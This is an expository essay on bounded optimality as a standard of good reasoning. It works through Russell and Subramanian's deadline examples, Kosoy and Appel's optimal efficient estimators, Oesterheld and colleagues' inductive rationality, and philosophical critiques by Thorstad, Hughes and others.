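An architecture M is a machine that runs programs. At each time step, M takes the program, the program's internal state and the latest observation, and produces a new internal state and an action. The action may be to do nothing, if the program is still calculating. Each program l that M can run therefore produces one agent function, written Agent(l, M). The feasible agent functions are the ones that some program produces:

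Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run }

Far fewer functions are feasible than computable. A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right output, but feasible on M only if a program running on M gives the right output at the right time.

To find the value of a program, written V(l, M, E), one runs l on M in the environment E and scores everything that then happens with a utility function. The designer supplies this function, and the program need not contain any representation of it. If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, the value is an average over a set of environments, weighted by their probabilities. Writing argmax for "the one with the highest value", the two main standards are:

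- Perfect rationality: f_opt = argmax V(f, E), over all agent functions f.
- Bounded optimality: l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run.

The perfectly rational function f_opt is usually not in Feasible(M), but the bounded-optimal program l_opt always exists, because M can hold only a finite number of programs. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or about 67 million bits, which can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Only a tiny fraction of them play legal chess, and at least one of those gets the best results under tournament conditions, though nobody knows which.

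### The case for bounded optimality

Someone who criticizes a reasoner for not being perfectly rational may be demanding behaviour that no program could produce on its machine. A reasoner that falls short of bounded optimality, by contrast, could have done better by running a different program. Once it runs the best program, no other program would improve its expected results. Further improvement would require a better machine or an easier environment.

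This argument relies on the principle that "ought implies can", which Smithies rejects for ideal standards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* distinguishes theorists who think people's limits are irrelevant to how people should reason from theorists who try to accommodate those limits. Even someone who thinks the limits are irrelevant needs another standard when designing a reasoner, because a designer can choose only among programs that the machine can run.

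Bounded optimality also explains why guessing, using rules of thumb and stopping early can be good reasoning, without treating them as exceptions. An essay published by Edge gives the example of someone deciding whether to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car, where a correct decision is of little use if it takes more than a few seconds. The essay suggests that when people depart from the classical theory of rationality, the theory may be the wrong standard. *Resource-rational analysis* develops this suggestion in cognitive science by treating human thought as the best use of limited computation. It aims to explain how the same mind can have impressive abilities and make apparently irrational mistakes.

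Bounded optimality suggests a way to allow for the cost of thinking, which Savage feared would lead to paradox. Suppose a contestant regularly has to name remote digits of π. If computing a digit costs more than it adds to the expected winnings, a program that always guesses does better than one that always computes. To compare the two programs, the designer only needs to know the prize, the cost of computing and roughly how often a guess is right. The axioms of probability apply to the designer's uncertainty about which questions will come up, but they do not require the program to have coherent credences, or any credences at all.

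In a later review, Russell adds that bounded optimality is closer than earlier standards to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. The best program may still be hard to understand. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Russell and Subramanian cite, discussed how a philosophy department might choose its doctoral students and concluded that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

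### Three procedures and an unknown deadline

Russell and Subramanian show how to find the best program for a simple kind of machine. The machine has several decision procedures, each with a run time and a quality, which is the expected reward for following its recommendation. The machine runs some of these procedures in a fixed order. When the deadline arrives, or when they have all finished, it acts on the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

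If the machine knows the deadline, it should run the highest-quality procedure that will finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second costs c, it should run the procedure for which quality minus c times the run time is highest. The problem is harder when the deadline is uncertain. In Russell and Subramanian's example, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds, and there are three procedures:

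- A has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds.
- B has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds.
- C has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds.

Suppose the machine runs A, then B, then C. A finishes after 2 seconds and B after 7. The chance that the deadline falls between those times is 0.5, and the machine then follows A. The chance that it falls later is 0.3, and the machine then follows B. C would need until the 14th second, so it never finishes. The value of this program is

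0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

If the machine runs only C, it has a recommendation in time with probability 0.3, so the value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The procedure with the best answers is therefore not the best program. The table adds other programs and shows how they would all do on a machine twice as fast.

| Program | Value | Value on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.375 |
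| C | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| A, then B | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| A, then B, then C | 0.25 | 0.435 |

No program is worth more than 0.25 on the slower machine. On the faster one, C is worth 0.455 and no program does better. So the speed of the machine determines whether running C alone is good reasoning, even though the procedures and the problem are the same.

In this example, running several procedures in sequence is no better than running B alone. A sequence can be much better when one procedure is quick and another is accurate, because the machine has a rough answer early and may get a good one later. Suppose the first procedure has quality 0.5 and takes 1 second, and the second has quality 0.9 and takes 5. Each is worth 0.45 alone, but running the first and then the second is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.61.

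Russell and Subramanian tested this on a simulated mail sorter that has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives. They gave it 40 neural networks to choose from, with the slower ones being more accurate. At the best rate of about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware. The gap grew when the letters arrived less regularly.

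They also give a step-by-step method for finding the best sequence. Some optimal sequence always has its procedures in order of increasing quality, so with n procedures there are only 2ⁿ sequences to consider, and the method avoids checking most of those. If the machine has to learn its procedures from experience, its losses are limited. For example, if each procedure it learns is within 0.02 of the best one with the same run time, and it misjudges the quality of each by at most 0.01, then the program it builds is within 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 of the best.

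These proofs cover only programs that run given procedures in a fixed order. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve when there are more kinds of program to choose from.

### Programs that need only a faster machine

Computer scientists rarely look for the fastest possible program. They are usually satisfied with one whose running time is within a constant factor of the best. Russell and Subramanian define a similar relaxation of bounded optimality. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be a version of M that is k times as fast. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

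V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n above n₀.

In other words, if l had a machine k times as fast, its worst results in complex environments would be at least as good as those of any other program on the original machine. The usual notion of an optimal algorithm is a special case, in which only correct answers have value and faster ones have more.

The relaxed standard allows universal programs, which remain asymptotically bounded-optimal however the value of an answer depends on time. A universal program runs a series of programs, each suited to a known deadline twice as long as the one before. In the example with three procedures, the best program for a 1-second deadline does nothing, the best programs for 2 and 4 seconds both run A, and the best program for 8 seconds runs C. The universal program runs all four in that order.

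This wastes a limited amount of time. Suppose the best program for some task acts after 7 seconds. The first deadline that is long enough is 8 seconds, and the series through that deadline takes at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds. For any time t, the first deadline that is long enough is less than 2t, and the series through that deadline takes less than 4t. So if each program in the series is the best for its own deadline, a machine four times as fast is enough to make up for the wasted time.

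On such a machine, the universal program in the example has A's recommendation after 0.5 seconds and C's after 2.75, so it is worth about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. A program designed with knowledge of how the deadline is distributed could do slightly better on the faster machine, at about 0.58.

Russell and Subramanian prove that the universal program works if a signal announces the deadline and the program stops at that signal. If instead the value of an answer changes with time in a known way, the program needs to stop when the answer reaches a target quality, which is much like the aspiration level in Simon's satisficing.

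### The best efficient estimate

Bounded optimality becomes a standard for belief if the program outputs credences and its value depends on their accuracy. Kosoy and Appel developed such a theory. They consider all efficient programs instead of those a particular machine can run, and they replace the set of environments with a distribution of questions for each size k. They measure accuracy by the average Brier score.

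Let t(x) be 1 if the right answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no, and let 𝔼 stand for the average over questions of size k. An efficient program P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every other efficient program Q,

𝔼[(P(x) − t(x))²] ≤ 𝔼[(Q(x) − t(x))²] + ε(k),

where ε(k) is an allowance that vanishes as k grows. In one strict version of the theory, it has to shrink faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other such power. Without an allowance, no program could meet the condition for most problems, because a competitor could always memorize the answers to a few more questions.

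The license plate is no better an example for this theory than for logical induction, because efficient primality tests exist. A narrower class of programs could justify a credence like the walker's 0.24. Kosoy and Appel mention that such a class could be used, but do not explore the idea.

A closely related condition concerns the errors that remain. A test S is an efficient program that looks at a question and at P's estimate, and outputs a number within fixed limits. The condition is that for every such test,

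|𝔼[(P(x) − t(x)) × S(x, P(x))]| ≤ ε(k).

This means that no efficient test can predict whether P's estimate is too high or too low. Suppose an efficient test output 1 on half the questions, where P was too high by 0.1 on average, and −1 on the other half, where P was too low by 0.1 on average. The average on the left would be 0.1. Subtracting 0.1 from P's estimate whenever the test output 1, and adding 0.1 whenever it output −1, would then give a program that was still efficient and had an average Brier score lower by 0.01.

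In general, an average of c on the left allows an improvement of about c² in the score. If P's score is within ε of the best, no test can produce an average above about √ε. The corrected program depends on the rough size of c, so Kosoy and Appel's proof gives it a few extra bits of information. They also prove the converse, that any estimator whose errors pass all these tests is optimal in the original sense.

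Kosoy and Appel compare the argument to finding the point on a flat surface nearest to a point outside it. The line between the two points meets the surface at a right angle, as in the proof that moving to the nearest coherent credences improves accuracy. Here the surface is the set of efficient programs and the outside point is the truth. Christiano and colleagues also wanted errors to be unrelated to estimates, but they judged this by the estimator's own estimates, while Kosoy and Appel's condition averages over the right answers.

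### A question whose best efficient answer is one half

A one-way function g is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A program can compute g(x) from x in polynomial time, but an efficient program given only g(x), for a random x, has almost no chance of finding an input that produces it. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP.

Suppose g is a one-way function that always gives different outputs for different inputs. Someone chooses two random bit strings of the same length, x and y. They reveal g(x) and y, and ask whether x has an odd number of 1s in the positions where y has a 1. For example, if x is 1011 and y is 0110, y has 1s in the second and third positions. In those positions x has a 0 and a 1, so the answer is yes.

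The answer follows from g(x) and y, because only one x produces that value of g(x). A coherent agent would therefore have a credence of 0 or 1. Kosoy and Appel prove that a constant estimate of 1/2 is nevertheless optimal among efficient programs.

The estimate 1/2 always has a Brier score of 0.25. Suppose an efficient program had an average score of 0.24. We could then guess the answer by saying yes with a probability equal to the program's estimate. The chance of a wrong guess would be the average distance between the estimate and the truth, which is at most the square root of the average squared distance, or √0.24 ≈ 0.49. The guesses would therefore be right at least 51% of the time. But Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved that anyone who could regularly do this could also reverse g, which contradicts the assumption that g is one-way. By the same argument, any efficient program's improvement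 on 0.25 must shrink faster than every power of 1/k.

The estimate of 1/2 therefore means that no efficient calculation can do better on questions of this kind. It does not describe how often this particular answer is yes, or a lack of information about x, since g(x) and y determine the answer.

### How much of probability theory remains

Optimal estimators obey many of the usual rules of probability, up to errors that vanish as k grows.

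Kosoy and Appel prove that P is approximately calibrated. Among the questions for which P's estimate is between a and b, the fraction with the answer yes is also between a and b, within a margin of √(ε/α), where α is the share of questions that receive such estimates. If P estimated 0.8 for a large group of questions and only 70% of the answers were yes, a competitor could get a better score by lowering those estimates to 0.7. If ε is 0.0001, the margin is 0.02 when a quarter of the questions are in the group and 0.1 when only 1% are, so the guarantee is weaker for estimates that P rarely gives. The proof again assumes that competitors may have some extra information.

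Optimal estimates are additive. If two claims cannot both be true, the sum of their optimal estimates is an optimal estimate that one or the other is true. The error in the sum is the sum of the two errors, and if no efficient test can predict either error, none can predict their sum.

**Independence.** Multiplying the estimates for two claims gives an optimal estimate that both are true if knowing the answer to one would not help an efficient program with the other. Kosoy and Appel prove this for cases where a program could have generated equivalent information for itself. Suppose two puzzles of the kind just described have different random strings. Someone working on the first puzzle can make up as many examples of the second as they like, with answers, so learning one more answer doesn't help them. The best efficient estimate that both answers are yes is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If the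 two puzzles were copies of each other, the theorem would not apply, and the right estimate would be 1/2.

Christiano and colleagues' heuristic estimators multiply the probabilities of two claims whenever nobody has found a link between them. Kosoy and Appel's theorem identifies a case where no link exists that an efficient program could use.

**Conditional probability.** One can estimate the probability of A given B by dividing the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for B, or by finding the best efficient estimator on the questions for which B is true. Kosoy and Appel prove that the two methods agree, though with larger errors if B is rarely true. With the two puzzles, the probability that both answers are yes, given that the first is yes, is (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2.

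This estimate also makes sense when the answer to the first puzzle is no. In ordinary logic, supposing a yes would then lead to a contradiction, from which anything follows. But Kosoy and Appel prove that if efficient programs cannot tell whether B is true, all optimal estimators of A given B give nearly the same answers on average across all questions, including those where B is false. It is unclear whether logical inductors handle impossible suppositions sensibly, so this is an advantage of the theory, at least for suppositions that are hard to refute.

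An optimal estimator therefore behaves much like a coherent agent while remaining uncertain about facts that follow from what it already knows. It follows the usual rules because an efficient program that detectably broke them could improve its score by correcting the mistake. This argument does not extend to certainty about every logical consequence, because an efficient program may be unable to detect that it is missing one.

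### Whether there is a best efficient estimator

A real machine can hold only finitely many programs, so one of them must be at least as good as all the others. But there are infinitely many efficient programs, and for some problems none of them is optimal.

Suppose the only question of size k is whether the kth program in some list ever stops. One efficient competitor always answers yes and another always answers no, so for each k one of them is right and has a Brier score of 0. An optimal estimator would have to do nearly as well as both for every large k, so its credence would have to be close to 1 when the program stops and close to 0 when it does not. Rounding its credences would then show which programs stop, with at most finitely many errors, and Turing proved that no program can do this. No optimal estimator exists here, because it would have to match each competitor even when that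 competitor is right by luck.

Kosoy and Appel give two ways around this. The first is to allow advice strings, which are short strings of extra information that the estimator receives for each size of question. In the example, a single bit of advice can reveal whether the kth program stops. More generally, advice can specify the short program that scores best on questions of that size in the time available. They use this to prove that every problem has an optimal estimator of a suitable kind. They suggest thinking of advice as the result of slow preparation that allows fast answers later. But the advice may take extremely long to compute, and in the halting example no program can compute it at all.

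The second way applies to problems they call samplable, for which an efficient program can generate questions together with their answers. They compare this to an exam in which the examiner knows the answers but the student cannot easily find them. For instance, an examiner can choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask whether the smaller one ends in a 3. A student who sees only the product may have no quick way to find the answer.

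For samplable problems, an optimal estimator can work without advice if the program that generates the questions also needs none. The estimator generates practice questions, tries every short program on them, and answers the real question with the program that had the lowest average squared error. If each run is limited to about a million steps, Kosoy and Appel's construction tries all roughly two million programs of up to 20 bits on 800 practice questions. That could take more than 10¹⁵ steps, but the total grows only polynomially with the limit on each run.

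Both existence theorems allow more error than the puzzle about one-way functions does. They allow so much that an answer counts as known even if finding it takes somewhat more than polynomial time, such as n^(log n) steps.

Like a student's exam preparation, the method for samplable problems works because the practice questions resemble the real ones. A mathematician with an open conjecture can easily generate theorems along with their proofs, but these may not resemble the conjectures that mathematicians find interesting and cannot settle. Nobody has an efficient way to produce practice questions with answers for such conjectures, so the second existence theorem does not apply.

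## Is bounded optimality a defensible standard of good reasoning?

The definition of bounded optimality depends on a set of environments, a machine and a measure of success, and critics can object to each. They can also ask what use the standard is to a reasoner who doesn't know which program is best.

### Environments that reward a fixed answer

Suppose a machine earns $1 for each license plate number it correctly classifies as prime or composite. For each plate, it can either print "composite" without testing the number or pay 5 cents for a test that is always right. In one city, the licensing office avoids primes, so 99% of the numbers are composite. A program that never tests earns an average of 99 cents a plate there, and a program that always tests earns 95 cents. In a second city, half the numbers are prime, so the first program earns an average of 50 cents a plate and the second still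 earns 95 cents.

The best program for the first city therefore ignores all the evidence about each number. Thorstad (2023) defends results of this kind in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*. Thorstad borrows Herbert Simon's image of a pair of scissors whose blades are the agent's limits and the structure of its environment. A method can be good in one environment and bad in another. In the first city, a test costs 5 cents and prevents a mistake only one time in a hundred, so it wastes money.

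Deciding which environments should count is harder. If the designer does not know which city the machine will work in, Russell and Subramanian's weighted average favours a program that never looks when the probability of the first city is above about 92%. If this probability is the designer's credence, unfounded certainty about the first city could make that program optimal. If it is a true frequency, it may be unknown, and a reasoner could be optimal by luck. Either way, someone has to decide which probabilities are right, and the definition does not specify how.

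### Answering to every efficient rival

Another approach is to judge an agent by how it treats rival advice, whatever its environment. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) develop such a standard in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each day it chooses from a list of options, estimates the reward it will get (a number from 0 to 1), and then receives the reward. It never learns what reward the other options would have given.

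The agent's rivals are hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option each day and promise a reward for taking it. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many days, the agent must have tested it by following its advice, and the hypothesis must have failed. Its record, which is the sum of reward minus promise over the test days, must fall without limit on the days when the agent rejects it.

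The first condition alone permits any choices, since an agent can always estimate 0. The second raises the estimates, and the first then requires the rewards to rise with them.

Suppose the machine that classifies plates works in the second city and never buys a test. It earns 50 cents on average, so its estimates cannot average more than that, and on infinitely many days they are below 95 cents. Another hypothesis recommends buying the test and predicts earnings of 95 cents. Its prediction is exactly right, so its record never drops below 0, and the machine cannot reject it without violating the conditions. To meet both conditions, the machine must therefore earn at least 95 cents on average. Similarly, it must earn at least 99 cents on average in the first city, provided that no quick calculation predicts where the few primes will appear. Neither result depends on assigning probabilities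 to the two cities.

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example using π. Each day the agent can take a sure amount or a bet that pays $0 or $1, depending on the value of a binary digit of π too remote for it to compute. If the sure amount alternates between 30 and 70 cents, an agent that meets both conditions must eventually average at least 60 cents a day. If it can't predict the digits, it can do so only by following the common-sense policy of betting when the sure amount is 30 cents and taking the sure amount when it is 70.

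Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent around a daily auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward, so hypotheses that overestimate too much go broke. Every hypothesis also receives a daily allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) dollars for hypothesis i on day n. The allowances for day 100 add up to less than 2 cents, and the daily total shrinks towards zero. But each hypothesis's total allowance over time grows without limit, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... does, so even a hypothesis that has overestimated many times can eventually afford to bid again.

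Like a logical inductor, the agent needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice each day, recommend a different one and promise the full dollar, and the agent would never test it.

The standard also handles a puzzle that coherent agents cannot solve. Option A pays 50 cents. Option B pays $1 if the agent's own program chooses A in this problem, and nothing otherwise. An omniscient agent knows what its program will choose. If it will choose A, B is worth more, and if it will choose B, A is worth more, so the agent cannot both know its choice and choose the better option. Under Oesterheld and colleagues' conditions, an agent learns to take the 50 cents, since B pays nothing whenever it is chosen. Bounded optimality gives the same answer, because a program that takes A earns more than one that takes B. But Oesterheld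 and colleagues warn that the designer who compares the programs may face similar puzzles.

They give up a good deal to do without a distribution. Their agent behaves sensibly only in the long run, and it pursues each day's reward without regard to later consequences. Someone also still has to choose the hypotheses. Bounded optimality remains the more useful standard where the environment is well known. The designer of a mail sorter, for example, can use records of past deliveries to ask which program will do best tomorrow. Where nobody can defend a distribution, calling a program optimal is no more justified than the guess about the distribution.

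### Perfect reasoning on a poor machine

If a machine has so little memory that it can hold only a program that prints "composite", that program is bounded-optimal in both cities, although it is wrong half the time in the second.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of "limitation." Saying that young children cannot run a mile in under four minutes describes what their bodies can do, while saying that they are not excellent runners evaluates their running. A child who makes the best possible use of short legs is still not an excellent runner. Similarly, the small machine makes the best possible use of its memory but is still very bad at identifying primes.

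In *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, Hughes defends a standard that takes account of both facts. It says that you should have a belief about something if you have a reliable way of getting it right, and otherwise you should suspend judgement. Hughes imagines Morris, who believes "p and q" but cannot reliably infer p from it. Morris suspends judgement on p, and Hughes thinks this is rational, just as it is rational for someone with bad eyesight not to say how many fingers an optician is holding up. If we find Morris irrational, we are judging him by our own abilities. A community of mathematical geniuses could equally call us irrational for failing to see that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms.

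But Hughes does not excuse every limitation. Suppose someone's brain is wired so that, on certain topics, she can't help giving too much weight to evidence that fits her existing views. Hughes still counts the resulting beliefs as irrational, because the way she forms them is unreliable. Under bounded optimality she could count as a perfect reasoner, if every program her brain can run has the same bias. Hughes thinks she should suspend judgement. If she can't, Hughes is willing to accept that no attitude open to her is rational.

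Hughes's condition seems a necessary addition. Knowing whether a program is the best one for its machine helps an engineer decide whether to rewrite it or buy more memory. But someone deciding whether to trust the machine's answers needs to know how often they are right, which can't be inferred from bounded optimality.

### Deciding how to decide

Even if a machine has a best program, finding it takes time and effort, and one can search well or badly. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives an example in which you can take $100 or a gamble that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. If you think the number is equally likely to be prime or not, both options are worth $100. Knowing the answer would be worth another $50, because you would collect $200 half the time and $100 the other half. You could try to work out the answer, but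 you would have to choose a method, perhaps with the help of a book on algorithms, which you would also have to choose.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, arranges such choices in levels. The lowest level contains only the two original options, the next adds ways of working out which is better, the one after that adds ways of choosing among those, and so on. Economists often explain why people choose imperfect actions by assuming that they choose the best procedure for deciding. But choosing a procedure may be just as hard as choosing an action, so it is odd to assume that people choose procedures perfectly but actions imperfectly. In practice everyone stops at some level, and *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) describes the task as explaining what would make stopping rational.

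Lipman proves that there is a set of options so complete that it includes every way the agent could resolve its uncertainty about the options in that same set. Constructing this set may require continuing beyond every finite level. The agent then takes whichever option looks best to it. On this account, only the economist has to think through the levels, in order to describe the agent's situation fully.

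Lipman's result shows that one can consistently assume an optimal choice of procedure, but "optimal" here means only that the procedure looks best to the agent, and Lipman allows that the agent's perceptions may be completely wrong. Thorstad also doubts that such models describe the problems limited agents face, since each further level of the regress takes more effort and helps less. Thorstad cites the economist Philippe Mongin's result that, under modest conditions linking good procedures to good results, the regress has a solution only if the agent's procedure ignores evidence and leads to the same action whatever the facts are.

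Bounded optimality avoids the regress because it applies to whole programs. A program's results already reflect any time it spends choosing methods, or choosing how to choose them, and the best program may do neither. Bounded optimality can also be a standard for evaluating designs without being a guide for the agent. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the Peano axioms are the standard of correct arithmetic for children and adults alike but are not advice on how to teach it.

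The reply weakens the case for the standard. Part of its appeal was that a reasoner who falls short of it could have done better, whereas nobody could have been logically omniscient. As Hughes points out, following the philosopher David Lewis, what someone "can" do depends on what we hold fixed. Lewis could speak Finnish, given his larynx and nervous system, but not given that he had never learned it. Similarly, a machine can run its best program, given its memory and speed. But given what anyone knows about finding that program, the machine may be no more able to run it than a thief is to open a safe whose combination he doesn't know. Blaming a reasoner for not running the best program can therefore be as unfair as blaming the walker for not knowing that 271 divides 7614829.

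We can still show that a program is not the best by finding another that does better on the same hardware, as Russell and Subramanian did with their mail sorter.

### Useful mistakes

Bounded optimality lets the designer choose what counts as success, and it allows success to depend on false beliefs. Suppose a climber has to jump a gap. She makes it 60% of the time if she is nearly certain that she will and 50% of the time otherwise. If success means survival, a program that gives her a credence of 0.99 is better than one that gives her an accurate 0.5, even though its average Brier score is worse (about 0.39 against 0.25).

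One remedy is to count only accuracy, as Kosoy and Appel do when they compare estimators by their Brier scores. The overconfident program then loses. But a program can still get a better total score by holding a bad belief about one question if this gives it better beliefs about others. Suppose a student is capable of only two attitudes to a textbook. She can be certain that it contains no mistakes and believe everything in it, or she can check each claim herself. Of the book's 1,000 claims, 990 are true, and she has time to check 100. If she trusts the book completely, her Brier scores add up to 11, with 10 for the false claims and 1 for her belief that there are none. If she checks 100 claims and gives the other 900 a credence of 0.5, her scores add up to at least 225. Trusting the book is a much better policy, but she may have excellent reasons to think that a book this long contains a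 mistake.

Thorstad finds the same gap between policy and result in ordinary decisions. Someone booking a hotel takes the first room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has three stars and includes breakfast. This is a sensible way to save time, but it may lead her to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a mediocre one at the top of her price range. The economist Frank Knight concluded in 1921 that it can be rational to be irrational, when thinking would take more time and effort than it is worth. Simon's followers usually avoid this paradox by counting any action as rational if it results from appropriate deliberation.

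Thorstad rejects Simon's solution because it forces us to give the procedure and its result the same grade. A well-known puzzle shows why this is a mistake. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but that would make the total $1.20, and the correct answer is 5 cents. These people may have good habits for deciding when to trust a quick answer, since checking every one would waste a great deal of time, but their answer is still a mistake that a moment's thought would correct.

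Bounded optimality can therefore justify at most having a program, not each belief the program produces, even when accuracy is all that counts.

Shortcuts can also be defended without appeal to their practical benefits. Karlan (2020), in *Reasoning with heuristics*, argues that they often make people's conclusions more accurate. For example, the heuristic Take the Best looks for one good reason to prefer one option to another, then stops. Karlan cites work in which it beat six other methods at predicting facts about cities. A perfect reasoner would gain by considering everything, but people who try to do so get confused. An ideal adviser who knew their limits would therefore often recommend a simple rule they can follow over a better one they would follow badly.

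Karlan defends heuristics only within limits. If you recognize the name Munich but not Dortmund, you can guess that Munich is the larger city, but Karlan counts this as good guessing, not as a way to form beliefs. Supporters of the same heuristic reported that it picked shares better than professional investors did, but later attempts to repeat the result failed. Heuristics also work well only in familiar surroundings, whereas a valid deduction from true premises leads to a true conclusion anywhere. Karlan therefore describes heuristic reasoning as a local maximum, the best that people can reach from where they are, and still judges it against ideal reasoning.

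### Which limits count

Carr objects that there is no privileged way to choose which limitations to excuse. In reply, Thorstad proposes holding fixed a person's cognitive architecture, which cognitive scientists define as the parts of a mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. It includes the capacity of working memory, but not the beliefs someone is holding there at the moment. Slow processing is therefore an excuse, but relying on a bad heuristic is not, since the same architecture could run a better one. Russell and Subramanian draw a similar distinction between a machine and its programs.

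Hughes doubts that limitations can be sorted into those that excuse bad reasoning and those that don't. Limited computing power can lead someone to suspend judgement, which is rational, or to guess, which isn't. Bias can lead someone to a prejudiced belief, but it can also lead someone who knows about it to suspend judgement, which is rational. The two proposals differ on the woman whose bias is built into her brain. If the bias is part of her architecture, Thorstad would apparently have to hold it fixed, while Hughes would still criticize her beliefs.

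Neither proposal removes the need for judgement. Hughes thinks it is acceptable for a taxi driver on a busy roundabout to decline to work out 9 × 12, but not for someone with overwhelming evidence of a friend's guilt to suspend judgement just because she does not want to believe it. Hughes admits to not knowing what separates the two cases. Thorstad concedes that people will disagree about where architecture ends, but replies that we accept other imprecise distinctions, such as the one between culpable and innocent ignorance. This reply seems fair. The line between hardware and software is usually clear enough in a computer, and where the corresponding line falls in a human being depends partly on what cognitive science finds.

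Carr also suspects that standards for limited reasoners are mere conventions. This suspicion draws on Dogramaci's view that communities settle on shared rules of inference so that their members can trust one another's testimony. Thorstad answers that one can reject this view and still make allowances for limits, for example by requiring people to use the most accurate methods they can. Hughes argues that treating the standards as conventions also gives the wrong verdicts. Suppose someone living among ordinary people can reliably see at a glance that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms. Her neighbours' rules forbid the inference, so if the standards are conventions, her belief is irrational. Hughes compares her to someone who can see a rabbit two miles away. Her neighbours' doubts do not make her belief that there is a rabbit irrational.

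Bounded optimality mostly supports Hughes here, because which program runs best on a given brain does not usually depend on what other people accept. But other people are part of the environment, so if success requires their trust, their conventions affect which program is best.

The charge that theories of bounded rationality depend on ordinary language is weaker against bounded optimality, because its definition mentions only programs, machines, environments and scores. The philosopher Robert Pasnau would instead begin by describing the most perfect state that beings like us could reach, then ask how much of it to expect of ordinary people. Thorstad objects that distance from a perfect state is a bad way to judge a method. If perfection includes recalling everything relevant to a question, someone who judges by a single remembered case is as far from perfection as possible, yet judging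 that way may be best when time is short.

Thorstad's broader proposal is to spend less effort asking what people should believe and more asking how they should inquire. The philosopher Abelard Podgorski asks how long someone may take to change their mind after receiving new evidence. Rules about belief alone can't settle this, because the answer depends on how the person ought to think the evidence over. The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds* adds that rules of coherence demand the same of toddlers and toads, although their minds are very different. Bounded optimality is more plausible as a norm of inquiry than as a norm of belief, since it was always a standard for programs.

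### What studies of human thinking can show

In resource-rational analysis, researchers specify a person's goal, environment and mental limits, derive the best behaviour under those limits, and compare it with what people do. Thorstad discusses a model of this kind for probability matching, which is people's tendency in many kinds of task to give each answer about as often as it is correct. Suppose the evidence makes a distant tree 70% likely to be a pine and 30% likely to be a birch. Someone who says "pine" every time will be right about 70% of such trees, which is the best possible rate. Someone who says "pine" for only 70% of them will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

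According to the model, people recall a few similar trees and go with the majority, rather than surveying everything they know. The table shows what would follow if each recalled tree had an independent 70% chance of being a pine.

| Trees recalled | How often the person says "pine" | How often the person is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 61% |
| 5 | 84% | 63% |
| no limit | 100% | 70% |

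If a right answer is worth $1 and recalling a tree costs 3 cents, a person who recalls one tree nets 55 cents on average, and one who recalls three nets about 52. Recalling one tree is the best policy when each recall costs between about 1.7 and 8 cents. Below that range it is better to recall three, and above it, to guess blindly. So a pattern of answers that looks like poor reasoning could come from the best program for a mind that finds remembering effortful.

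These calculations show only that matching could be optimal. To show that it is, researchers would have to measure independently how much effort remembering takes. If they infer the effort from people's answers, they can make almost any behaviour look optimal by choosing a suitable value. A person might also match probabilities for another reason, such as looking for a pattern in a random series.

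In *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) explains why researchers assume optimality. When behaviour differs from the predicted optimum, they look for a constraint they have left out, add it to the model and derive a new optimum. The remaining differences point to further constraints. Fleig-Goldstein compares this to how astronomers after Newton used small departures from predicted orbits to learn more about the solar system. The method can produce good evidence about how the mind works. But the researchers assume optimality throughout, so a close final fit is not an independent test of that assumption.

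A successful test would not establish the norm either. Fleig-Goldstein notes that optimality in this tradition means being able to get what one wants, and does not concern norms for revising beliefs or keeping them coherent. Someone who thinks that good reasoning requires coherence can accept every finding and conclude that people are efficiently irrational. The findings do undermine the common inference that people who make systematic errors are using their minds badly. Whether that inference fails in a given case depends on the costs. If recalling a tree cost a tenth of a cent, the person who answered after recalling one would lose more than 5 cents on every tree compared with someone who recalled five.

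## What guarantees about the long run say about a belief held now

A logical inductor can reason arbitrarily badly on finitely many days and still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its credences on those days can be changed in any way, and give the example of setting every credence to 0 on the 23rd day. Efficient traders still cannot exploit it, because exploitation requires unlimited gains, and a trader can gain or lose only a limited sum over a finite number of days.

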